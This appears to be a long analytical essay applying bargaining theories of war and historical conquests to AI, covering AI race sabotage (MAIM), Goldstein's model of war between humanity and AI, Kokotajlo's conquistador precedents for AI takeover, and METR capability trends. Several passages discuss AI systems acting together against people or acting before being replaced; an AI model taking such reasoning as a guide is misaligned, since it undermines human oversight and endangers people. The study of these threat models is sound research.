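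A slower change is easier to settle because the declining party can benefit from its advantage while it lasts. Take the rise from 0.3 to 0.7 again, with δ at 0.9. Fighting at once is worth 5.6 in total to the declining party. If the rise happens within one round, waiting is worth at most 4.96, so it fights. If the same rise takes three rounds, in equal steps, the declining party can keep the whole prize for those three rounds. Waiting is then worth about 5.92, so it prefers peace. Patience, which led Olson's ruler to spare his subjects, makes war more likely here: with δ at 0.99, the rise would have to take about 24 rounds for the declining party to prefer peace.

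How much a war would destroy also matters. If fighting would destroy only 5 per cent of the prize, patient parties can't settle a rise of much more than 5 percentage points. If it would destroy half, they can settle any change, because a settlement would fail only if the rise exceeded 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

### Shifts that come from striking first or giving ground

Power can also shift without either side growing. A country that decides to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first, and Powell shows that a large first-strike advantage can cause war in the same way that rapid growth can. Suppose each of two equal armies would win 65 per cent of the time if it struck first and 35 per cent if its rival did. With c at 0.2, any division of the prize would leave at least one side wanting to attack. Fearon compares such countries to gunslingers who would each rather live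 in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been large enough to cause war without other disputes, and did not find leaders reasoning that way even in 1914.

A concession can also shift power. In 1939, the Finns refused to give Stalin some small islands partly because they feared he would use them to press for more. Fearon later showed that such a dispute need not end in war if the parties can divide the territory in small enough steps, since each concession then changes each side's odds in a war only slightly. Conceding a mountain pass is more dangerous because whoever gets it may become much stronger at once.

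Powell describes one way war can start without a shift in power. A country may be able to deter its rival forever but find that doing so costs more than fighting one war to remove the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried about paying indefinitely for enough weapons to deter the Soviet Union, and wrote to his secretary of state that "the cost would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. A large, stable gap is therefore not always safe, but it is safer if the parties can keep the peace cheaply.

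Historians disagree about how often preventive motives have mattered. A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, while Jack Levy thinks such motives are rarely enough on their own to cause a war. Statistical tests are difficult because, as *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out, the theory concerns the shifts leaders expected, and measures of power record only what happened.

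### When a country chooses to arm

In Powell's main example, the rising party's strength grows whatever it does. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, object that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a decision to arm. A government that knows a weapons programme would provoke an attack has a good reason not to start one. If its rival can see everything it does, the threat of preventive war deters it from arming, and there is peace. War can break out only if the rival is unsure whether the government is arming.

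The figures in the table can show what this uncertainty does. Suppose a country's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.7 if it is secretly building a weapon and stay at 0.3 if it isn't. Its rival would get 0.56 a round by attacking. By waiting, it would get 0.44 if there is a weapon and 0.76 if there isn't. It does better to attack if it thinks the weapon is more than 62.5 per cent likely, so it may well attack a country that has no weapon. If war destroyed only a tenth of the prize, it would attack on a suspicion of about 28 per cent. (Debs and Monteiro's own model is more complex, since the decision to arm depends on how likely the rival is to attack.)

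The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 seems to fit this account. The US government said that Iraq had forbidden weapons programmes, and inspectors found no stockpiles after the war.

The objection changes the remedy more than the basic theory. Countries can't do much about a rival whose economy is growing faster, but they may prevent a war over a weapon by letting each other inspect laboratories and factories. Inspections work only if they would find the weapon in time and an attack would still be effective enough to deter anyone from building it.

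### Why strength can spoil a deal

A threat also contains a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. If someone says "one more step and I shoot", the listener has a reason to stop only if he believes that he won't be shot after stopping. Schelling, who gave this example, thought such assurances were as important as the threats themselves. A very strong party may find it harder to make them believable, because nothing stops it from coming back with another demand.

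Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, argues that weak countries sometimes resist strong ones to show that they won't be easy victims in future. A strong country could allow for this by demanding less or offering something in return. But its strength makes it more likely to underestimate how much the weak country values its reputation, and so to demand too much. Sechser has since applied the idea to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse*.

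*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) lists 210 cases in which one country demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The target complied fully in 87 of them, or 41 per cent. The threatening country succeeded 36 per cent of the time when it spent more on its military than the target did, and 60 per cent of the time when it didn't. Countries with nuclear weapons succeeded in only six of 33 cases (18 per cent) against targets without them, compared with 46 per cent of all other cases.

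These comparisons don't show that strength causes threats to fail, because strong countries may pick harder cases. Many targets also give in to strong countries before an explicit threat, and the dataset leaves those cases out.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro avoid this problem with an experiment in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*. They had 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognize China's claim to islands that Japan administers. They randomly varied which of the two countries had the stronger forces in the region. They also varied whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

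Respondents who read that China was stronger were less confident that it would leave American forces alone if it got the islands, but thought it more likely to carry out its threat if it didn't get them. The effect on the threat's credibility was about twice as large, so on balance Chinese strength made respondents more willing to give in. A record of keeping agreements made China's assurances more believable without weakening its threats, and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

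The experiment therefore supports the claim that strength undermines assurances, but not the stronger claim that it makes coercion fail overall. Cebul and colleagues suggest that extra strength could make coercion less likely to succeed when everyone already believes the threat, because it would then add little except fear of further demands. Members of the public answering a survey may also reason differently from leaders who face the consequences.

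Keeping agreements can be as important as being able to enforce them. Before giving up his nuclear programme in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought assurances from the United States that it would not try to remove him, and received them. In 2011, American forces intervened against his government, which gave other rulers with weapons programmes good reason to doubt such assurances.

### States racing to build AI

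Suppose two governments expect that whichever first builds a far more capable AI system will be able to disarm the other. The government that is behind has the same reason to attack as the declining party in Powell's model. The leader could promise to share the benefits, but its rival would have to trust a government that might soon have nothing to fear from it. The promise is especially hard to believe if the lead would be a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to dominate all rivals.

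In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage. They argued that any state making an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project, by hacking it or, if that failed, bombing its data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already roughly described the situation. To make it more stable, they suggested that governments build data centres far from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate.

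Debs and Monteiro's theory gives this proposal some support. Building such a system is a choice, so a government that expects sabotage may decide not to try. Sabotage can also require far less of the attacker than war, which makes the threat easier to believe. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to delay Iraq's nuclear programme, and the raid did not lead to a full-scale war between the two countries.

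Critics of the proposal, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford and analysts at RAND, doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A government can see missiles arriving and then retaliate, but sabotage has to come before the breakthrough, and there may be no clear sign that one is near. Satellites can find a data centre but cannot show what its computers are running. A developer could also spread its work over many sites, or keep copies of a model and resume training a few weeks after an attack. Defenders can reply that deterrence often works without an exact red line, as long as a government believes it is taking a serious risk.

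But in the example above, the less a country would lose by attacking, the less evidence it needed before doing so. Governments that can sabotage each other's AI projects with little loss to themselves might do so often and on slight suspicion, and a victim that mistook a limited attack for the start of a war might retaliate more severely.

Measures short of preventive war could sometimes be enough. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising one is hostile. Limited containment reduces what a hostile rival gains by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. The declining state can then avoid preventive war even when it expects a large shift in power. This applies only when the two sides' aims may be compatible. Restricting a rival's access to advanced chips might work in the same way, though the rival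 could also take it as proof of hostility.

AI companies complicate all these arguments because they improve their systems mainly to sell them. If the companies stopped, even a government with no military ambitions would lose tax revenue and useful products, so a rival may see AI progress as more like economic growth than a weapons programme. The more governments treat AI progress as something they can't stop, the less Debs and Monteiro's reassurance applies.

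### Humanity as the declining party

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same theory to a conflict between people and AI systems. He considers systems with roughly human-level power that can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. He leaves out much stronger systems because a model of war is of little use when one side is vastly more powerful.

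Humanity would usually be the declining party. It could expect AI systems to become more capable, perhaps in sudden jumps, and would therefore doubt any agreement the systems made while they were weaker. Knowing this, the systems might attack before people did. Goldstein points out that some of the most likely subjects of negotiation would change the balance of power. A system would become stronger if people let it improve itself and weaker if it accepted an off-switch. Each would be a concession like Finland's islands, though a right to limited improvement might be easier to divide into small steps than a switch that either works or doesn't.

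Goldstein thinks people and AI systems would also be unusually likely to misjudge each other's strength. They would have no previous wars with each other to learn from, and tests of AI capabilities don't show how likely either side would be to win one. They might also find it hard to limit a war once it began. Human enemies have sometimes agreed, without discussing it, to spare cities or stay on their own side of a river. Such limits are easiest to keep when each side has something similar to lose. AI systems might have no civilians or cities of their own, and their data centres might be in human cities.

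His argument depends on AI systems being able to act together against people. He argues that they would not need a government to do this, since rebels in civil wars often have little central organization. Another difficulty is that the system making a deal today may not be the one that becomes powerful. Developers regularly replace their models, and a successor might have different goals. A system that expected to be replaced would be in the position of the declining party, which could give it a strong reason to make a deal or to act against people while it still could.

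Unlike Germany facing Russia in 1914, people build the systems whose growth they fear, and could decide to slow down. Goldstein therefore recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. Fearon found a similar solution in the history of European diplomacy, where a country that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make gains too, so that they would have less reason to attack it. But a limit on AI would require competing companies and governments to bind one another, which is the problem discussed in the previous section.

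### Binding a party that will be stronger later

Seventeenth-century English kings had trouble borrowing because lenders knew they might not be repaid. In 1672, Charles II suspended payments on much of his debt. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the revolution of 1688 solved this problem by giving Parliament control of taxation and making judges more independent of the Crown. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and by the 1730s the government could borrow at about 3 per cent. Limits on the king made the state stronger because people were now willing to lend to it.

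Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that borrowing costs stayed high for decades after 1688 and depended heavily on wars, so the new institutions may have had a smaller or slower effect than North and Weingast thought. A bigger difficulty in applying this case to AI is that a government with a decisive lead might face nobody able to remove it, whereas Parliament could enforce its limits because it had removed one king and could remove another. Developers could instead train the government's AI systems to refuse orders that broke a treaty or a constitution, but outsiders would need to know that nobody could secretly retrain them.

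Inspectors could verify how many advanced chips a country has and what it uses them for. This would not stop a country from breaking its word, but it would let others respond while they still could. Inspection works best when a dangerous project needs something large and visible, so it would be less effective if a better algorithm let developers do the same work on fewer chips. Inspections can also reveal what a country most wants to hide. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan was stronger than the Russians believed, but it could not prove this without endangering its plan of attack. Similarly, an AI developer that proved how capable its system was might help rivals copy or sabotage it.

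**Rights for AI systems.** Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein consider a situation where people and AI systems would each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. Promising peace would not change this, since each side would still gain by breaking the promise. They propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. The two sides could then make many small, beneficial trades, and either side would lose all the later ones if it attacked. In Powell's terms, trade raises c, and if war would destroy half of what there is to divide, no change in power makes war worthwhile.

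Small trades are easier to trust than one grand bargain because neither side risks much on any single exchange. Salib and Goldstein think a right against mistreatment would do less, since people would not keep gaining from respecting it. As with comparative advantage, the main weakness is that trade protects people only while they produce something the systems want. Property rights could even shorten that period by letting the systems buy the computing power and robots that would make them independent of people.

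## What technological leads decided in past conquests and wars

The conquest of Mexico is the best-known case of a small group with better technology bringing down an empire, but writers on AI disagree about how much of the result the technology explains. In 1520 the Tlaxcalans, a people of central Mexico, made a deal with the Spanish adventurer Hernán Cortés. They sheltered him after the Aztecs drove his men out of their capital, then joined him in destroying the Aztec empire. The Spanish soon became far stronger than the Tlaxcalans, broke the treaties they had signed with their native allies, and ruled the whole region.

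### Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztecs had several million subjects, and over 200,000 people lived in their island capital, Tenochtitlan. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes what followed in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Cortés gained allies who resented Aztec rule, entered the city as a guest and took the emperor hostage. His expedition was illegal, so the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his army. In the summer of 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards, who escaped with heavy losses. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, and took the city after a three-month siege.

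Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with fewer than 170 men, just as an Inca civil war was ending. The economic historian Philip Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, notes that Pizarro had no native allies at that stage. His men surprised the emperor Atahualpa's bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000, captured him, collected a ransom of 13 tons of silver and over 6 tons of gold, and killed him. The Incas rebelled in 1536, and 190 Spaniards in Cuzco held out for a year against more than 100,000 of them. But the rebels wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, the conquerors fought a civil war among themselves, and resistance lasted until 1572.

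The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque wanted ports from which Portugal could control Indian Ocean trade. He usually had about a thousand soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. He took Goa in 1510, lost it within months and retook it that November with help from a local ally. He captured Malacca in 1511, failed at Aden in 1513 and secured Hormuz in 1515.

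| | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean ports |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | 500, later 1,000 | Under 170 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 80,000 to 200,000 | None at first, some Inca generals later | Important in several places |
| Epidemic | Smallpox from 1520 | Probable, but its nature is disputed | None that helped |
| Time taken | Two years for the capital | One year for the emperor, 40 for the country | About five years |

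Hoffman accepts that smallpox helped Cortés defeat the Aztecs but doubts that it decided the war, although many people credit disease with the American conquests. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan a few months before the city fell, and it killed the new emperor. But it also killed Cortés's allies, and enough Aztec warriors survived to make the siege long and bitter. Smallpox may not have reached the Incas before Pizarro did, though some epidemic had. Hoffman adds that Chinese or Ottoman invaders would have had the same immunity as the Spaniards, and that immunity gave the Portuguese no advantage in Asia, where people had lived with the same diseases for centuries.

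### Precedents for an AI takeover

Some people assume that an AI system starting with almost no money or equipment could take over the world only with godlike technology. Kokotajlo offers the three conquests as counterexamples. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Small groups with a tiny share of the world's resources conquered large regions quickly.
2. Their technology, strategy and diplomacy were better than their opponents', but not enormously better.
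3. They began with little knowledge of the places they invaded, and they fought among themselves.
4. So a small AI-equipped force with a similar lead might succeed too, in mildly favourable circumstances.

To support the second step, Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known it much better. He thinks the Spaniards' other advantage was experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. An AI system would have no such experience, but he suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this.

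In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as largely a matter of persuading people to obey. A conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies, and fights a larger one with their help. By analogy, people with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and the advisers might end up in charge.

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. He added the words "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion, then removed them after reading three long histories. Albuquerque's success supports his conclusion, but the American cases are harder to judge. Even if an epidemic had killed nine-tenths of the Aztecs, they would still have greatly outnumbered the Spaniards. But an empire that has lost its rulers and many of its farmers may lose more than nine-tenths of its ability to field an army.

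The native allies raise a bigger problem. At the final siege, Spaniards made up roughly one in a hundred of the attackers, or fewer. Readers of the talk pointed out that the peoples of Mexico were already hostile to one another and sought allies for their own purposes. To the Tlaxcalans, the war could look like a victory over an old enemy with some foreign help. The Spaniards then took over the existing tribute system and worked through local nobles, since at first they did not speak the languages. This fits Kokotajlo's account of takeover as diplomacy very well, but it fits less well with the idea of a small force overpowering a large society, because most of the force came from that society.

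The three cases he chose were also all successes. He replies that the Aztecs and Incas had the two biggest empires in the Americas, so there were no failed attempts to conquer others of that size. In the talk he estimated that half a dozen to a dozen other parties wandered the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. In Africa, Portugal tried to repeat Spain's American victories and failed. Estimating how often a small force with a modest lead succeeds requires counting these expeditions as well.

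The conquerors also had backing from Spain and Portugal, which sent ships and reinforcements, though far less than their full strength. Kokotajlo accepts that Cortés and Pizarro may have got their audiences by claiming to speak for a great king. An AI system acting against its developers would have no such state behind it, though it might find a government or company willing to help. The conquests are good evidence that a takeover would not need invincible weapons, but much weaker evidence about how likely a takeover would be.

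### Why Europeans had better guns

Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914. Industrial weapons can explain much of the later expansion, but not the land Europeans already controlled in 1800, when industry had barely begun in Britain. Hoffman argues that Europeans had become the best users of gunpowder, a Chinese invention. He first made this argument in a 2012 article, *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, using a model of a contest between rulers.

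Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, which could be territory or glory. One buys z₁ units of military force at a cost of c₁ each, and the other buys z₂ at c₂ each. The first wins with probability z₁/(z₁ + z₂), the same formula that Garfinkel and Skaperdas use for armed conflict when m is 1. If each ruler buys force until another unit would cost more than it adds to his expected winnings, the total is

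z₁ + z₂ = P / (c₁ + c₂).

Rulers also have to pay a fixed sum to set up an army and a tax system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is 100, the fixed sum is 10 and a unit of force costs each ruler 1. Each buys 25 units, wins half the time and expects a net gain of 50 − 25 − 10 = 15, so both fight. If a unit costs one ruler 3 instead, he would win only a quarter of the time and expect to lose 3.75, so he stays out and there is no war.

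Hoffman assumes that rulers learn by fighting, so spending on gunpowder warfare improves the weapons. Western Europe had many rulers who valued victory highly, could raise money cheaply and were fairly evenly matched. They fought constantly and copied whatever worked. China and Japan had long periods in which one ruler dominated and had less reason to keep improving his guns. Private adventurers then took European methods overseas. In the Caltech interview *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, Hoffman says gunpowder was so important for conquest because it let a few people exert great influence.

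The model explains how a whole region could stay ahead of the rest of the world even though no country in it kept a lead for long. Heath (2018), a historian reviewing the book, objects that Hoffman treats all rulers as if they weighed costs and benefits in the same way. She also thinks he makes global conquest look inevitable, skips over the long period in which armed trade turned into territorial rule, and neglects how the people whose land Europeans invaded responded.

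Another difficulty is that Hoffman defines technology so broadly that better technology would explain every victory. He says the term has to cover everything that made victory more likely, including training, supply, discipline and administration. There are good reasons to include these, since a musket is of little use to an untrained soldier.

The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that military innovation does not explain European expansion before industrialization. Warfare within Europe had come to depend on very large armies and on lines of musketeers firing in volleys, but European expeditions overseas had neither. Sharman thinks they succeeded by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful states. For most of this period, Europeans traded in Asia because Asian rulers let them. According to a summary in Arab News' *What We Are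 Reading Today*, his book *Empires of the Weak* also gives weight to disease in the Americas and argues that Europeans dominated the sea because Asia's land empires took little interest in it.

That last point is a weaker objection to Hoffman than it looks, because armed ships let their owners seize ports and charge other merchants for safe passage even if a rival doesn't bother to compete at sea. Sharman's case is much stronger on land. In *Arms and the Asian*, Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) describe Mexico and Peru as deeply unequal contests because the Spaniards had steel and guns and their enemies had neither, whereas Asian armies had both. They add that Pizarro's 168 men and 67 horses could not have brought down the Mughal Empire.

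Guns spread quickly. People in western India were using firearms by the 1490s, before the Portuguese arrived. In 1519 the central Asian prince Babur attacked Bajaur, where the defenders had never seen matchlock guns and made obscene gestures at the noise. His gunners shot eight or ten of them in a day, and after that the defenders kept their heads down. Babur defeated the sultan of Delhi in 1526 with the help of cannon and gunners, at least one of whom was probably from the Ottoman Empire. Within about ten years, firearms were common in the armies of northern India. The artillery fortress was the only European asset that worked everywhere, and it protected what its owners had already taken.

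In *Imperialism and Technology*, the historian Daniel Headrick examines where particular technologies worked. Horses and steel helped the Spanish defeat the Aztecs and Incas, but Europeans could not extend their conquests into the grasslands of North and South America, where several peoples had acquired horses. Malaria and other diseases kept Europeans out of most of Africa for four centuries. In the nineteenth century, steamboats carried them up its rivers, quinine protected them from malaria, and new rifles made conquest easier. By the end of that century, their opponents were getting modern rifles too. Aircraft restored the advantage for a time, but after 1945 insurgents defeated France, the Soviet Union and the United States on the ground, although all three controlled the air.

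Headrick distinguishes power over nature from power over people, and thinks the latter often does not last. A steamboat can travel upstream regardless of people's opinions, but people can resist an invader by buying rifles, hiding in forests or waiting for the invader to give up. His account fits the evidence better than a general claim that technology does or does not win wars. It is also harder to use for prediction, because we can usually tell which environments suited a new weapon only afterwards.

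### New Zealand's Musket Wars

It is hard to separate the effect of weapons in European conquests because Europeans and the people they invaded also differed in many other ways. The Māori tribes that fought one another in early nineteenth-century New Zealand had the same language, diseases and methods of war, but some got muskets before others.

The Ngāpuhi, a Māori tribe, lived in the far north of New Zealand, where European ships stopped for supplies. Their first few muskets helped them little. In about 1807 the neighbouring Ngāti Whātua ambushed a Ngāpuhi war party at Moremonui and beat it with traditional weapons. One survivor, Hongi Hika, decided that he needed far more guns. He visited England in 1820 and met George IV. On the way home he acquired some 300 muskets in Sydney, partly in exchange for presents he had received.

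In 1821 Hongi set out with about 2,000 men, perhaps half of whom had muskets. Over the next two years he attacked tribes around present-day Auckland, in the Waikato and at Rotorua, where his men dragged their canoes overland to reach an island in a lake. The defenders had few guns or none, and some of the attacks killed hundreds of people or more.

The lead lasted about ten years. Other tribes grew potatoes and prepared flax to trade to Europeans for muskets, and they rebuilt their fortified villages to withstand gunfire. Preparing flax took so much work that tribes raided for captives to do it, so the race to get guns caused some of the fighting. By the 1830s most tribes had muskets, attacking had become much more dangerous, and large campaigns were rarer. The wars had killed perhaps 20,000 people. Muskets were only one cause, since many campaigns avenged older defeats, and potatoes let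 war parties travel further and stay away longer.

On the New Zealand mainland, a tribe that lost a battle could often retreat, find a trader and return with muskets a few years later. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres to the east, had nowhere to retreat to and no time to arm, even if they had wanted to. In 1835 some 900 people from two Māori tribes that had lost their land in the wars arrived with guns. The 1,700 or so Moriori had banned killing centuries earlier, and after a long debate they decided to keep the ban and offer to share the islands. The newcomers killed about 300 of them and enslaved the others, and in 1862 only 101 were left.

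### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It used two to help end the war with Japan. It did not force the Soviet Union to disarm or leave eastern Europe, although some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, thought it should threaten war if the Soviets refused international control of atomic energy. During those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin.

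One explanation is that the nuclear monopoly gave the United States less of an advantage than it seemed to. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, the country had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to use, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from advancing into western Europe.

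Other explanations concern what Americans wanted. Voters wanted the troops home after a long war. President Truman disliked the idea of using the bomb again because it killed so many women and children. An unprovoked attack would have horrified the allies whose airfields the bombers needed. The United States was already getting much of what it wanted by other means, such as occupying Japan and paying to rebuild western Europe.

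American leaders also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949, intelligence analysts still considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. In Powell's model, a declining party fights because it expects its rival to catch up soon, so a government that overestimates its lead has less reason to attack. American leaders might have held back even if they had known the right date, because war would have destroyed so much of Europe.

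If the United States held back mainly because its arsenal was small, the case is weak evidence that a country with a more usable lead would show restraint. Later events suggest that the size of the arsenal was not the only reason. By 1953 the United States had over a thousand nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had perhaps 120, yet Truman and then Eisenhower fought and ended the Korean War without using any. But by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated against American allies, so the two periods are not directly comparable. Headrick mentions nuclear weapons as an exception to his general finding that states with a technological advantage are tempted to use it.

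The American nuclear monopoly ended after four years because the Soviet Union built its own bomb, with help from spies. The United States did not use force to prevent this. In 1946 it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, with inspections, but the Soviet government refused, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the inspections were in place. This case does not show whether rivals could copy a lead in AI as quickly.

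### When the larger side loses

Case studies can support almost any view of how much strength matters in war, so *How the Weak Win Wars*, by the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), examines 197 wars between very unequal sides since 1800. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, and included a war if that halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965, the United States had 194 million people and about 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had 19 million and 256,000. Even after halving, the ratio was about 50 to 1.

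The strong side won about 70 per cent of the wars, but its share of victories fell steadily over time. The table combines figures from the article and from Arreguin-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*.

| Period | Wars | Won by the strong side | Opposite strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 5.9% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 10.1% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 16.1% |
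| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 22.2% |

The last column shows his explanation. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's forces. An indirect one tries to break the enemy's will, either by guerrilla warfare or by what he calls barbarism, such as killing civilians or bombing them for no military purpose. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the strong side won 76 per cent of the time. When they used opposite kinds, the weak side won 63 per cent of the time. These wars also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years against 2.7. He thinks strong countries lose them because their leaders and voters expect a quick victory and lose patience when it doesn't come.

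Arreguín-Toft attributes the trend to imitation. After 1945, rebels in Algeria, Cuba and elsewhere copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla methods, while the great powers were preparing for tank battles in Europe. In Vietnam, American troops won nearly all the large battles, and the North then shifted towards guerrilla war. Brutality can defeat guerrillas, but Arreguín-Toft thinks it usually ruins the chance of ruling the country afterwards. Russia conquered the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus between 1830 and 1859 partly by cutting down the Chechen forests that hid them. France used torture to break the rebel network in Algiers in 1957, but left Algeria five years later.

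Andrew Mack's older theory is that strong countries lose because they have less at stake. Arreguín-Toft replies that they often care a great deal, as Britain did about South Africa, and that Mack's theory can't explain why they lose more often than they used to.

His own theory explains only a small part of that change. If the strong side wins 76 per cent of wars with similar strategies and 37 per cent of wars with opposite ones, the shift towards opposite strategies shown in the table would have lowered its success rate from about 74 to 67 per cent. It actually fell from 88 to 49 per cent. Of the wars on his list that began after 1949, the strong side lost 12 with similar strategies and only seven with opposite ones.

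Some of the coding is also doubtful. The article describes Vietnam as a war of opposite strategies, but its appendix lists it as one of similar strategies. The article counts stalemates, including the Korean War, and wars still in progress as defeats for the strong side. It classifies a bombing campaign as barbarism if the campaign killed civilians and continued after the attacker's own assessments had cast serious doubt on it. Failed bombing was therefore more likely to be classified as barbarism, which makes the link between barbarism and failure less surprising. The article also has no information on strategy for more than 20 of the wars.

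The list of wars is a biased sample of unequal contests because it leaves out every case in which a weak country gave in without fighting. The kind of war has also changed. Many wars before 1914 were fought to seize territory, while many after 1945 were fought to keep colonies whose inhabitants had foreign support and a widely accepted claim to independence. A strong side could do worse in the later kind even if its military advantage was as great as ever.

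The most serious limitation for the question of technology is the definition of "strong". Arreguín-Toft measured size, as population multiplied by soldiers, and deliberately left out weapons. China therefore counts as the strong side in the Second Opium War, which it lost to Britain and France, and in its 1894–1895 war with Japan, which it also lost. The Arab states count as the strong side against Israel in 1967. In these wars the smaller side won with better equipment, better organization or both. A small group with much better AI than its opponents would count as "weak" in this data, so the growing success of the weak is no reason to think that such a group would lose.

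## Whether AI gaps are larger and faster than earlier ones

Muskets gave the Ngāpuhi a lead of about ten years over their neighbours, and the atomic bomb gave the United States a four-year lead. Whether leads in AI are larger or change faster depends on who is ahead of whom. The leading developers compete with one another, other countries and users of free models trail them, and people without AI compete with the systems themselves. Each gap has a size, a speed at which it changes, and a breadth, which is the range of tasks it covers.

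### How fast AI systems are improving

The best-known measure of speed comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a three-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes people three hours.

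*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists some of the results. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

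They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about six and a half months for the period since 2019 and a little over four months for models released since 2023, so the pace has increased.

The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. But if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed one model's estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

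Equal multiples in AI time horizons do not always reflect equal progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress of 2023 and 2024 look less impressive, but not the progress since.

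### How a lag becomes a gap

Suppose a follower reaches every level of capability L months after the leader, and horizons double every D months. The leader's horizon is then

2^(L/D)

times the follower's. The table gives this ratio at the pace METR first reported in 2025 and at the latest one.

| Follower's lag | Horizons double every 7 months | Horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 1.2 | 1.3 |
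| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10.1 |

The leader's horizon is therefore now 3.2 times that of a follower that has stayed six months behind, up from 1.8 times. To keep the ratio at 1.8, the follower would have had to cut its lag to about three months.

The difference in hours grows even when the ratio stays the same. If the leader's horizon is 27 hours, a follower three months behind has a horizon of about 15. After another year at the same pace, the horizons would be about 270 and 150 hours. The larger difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to hand over a month-long project, but little to a customer whose jobs all take a day, since either model could do most of them.

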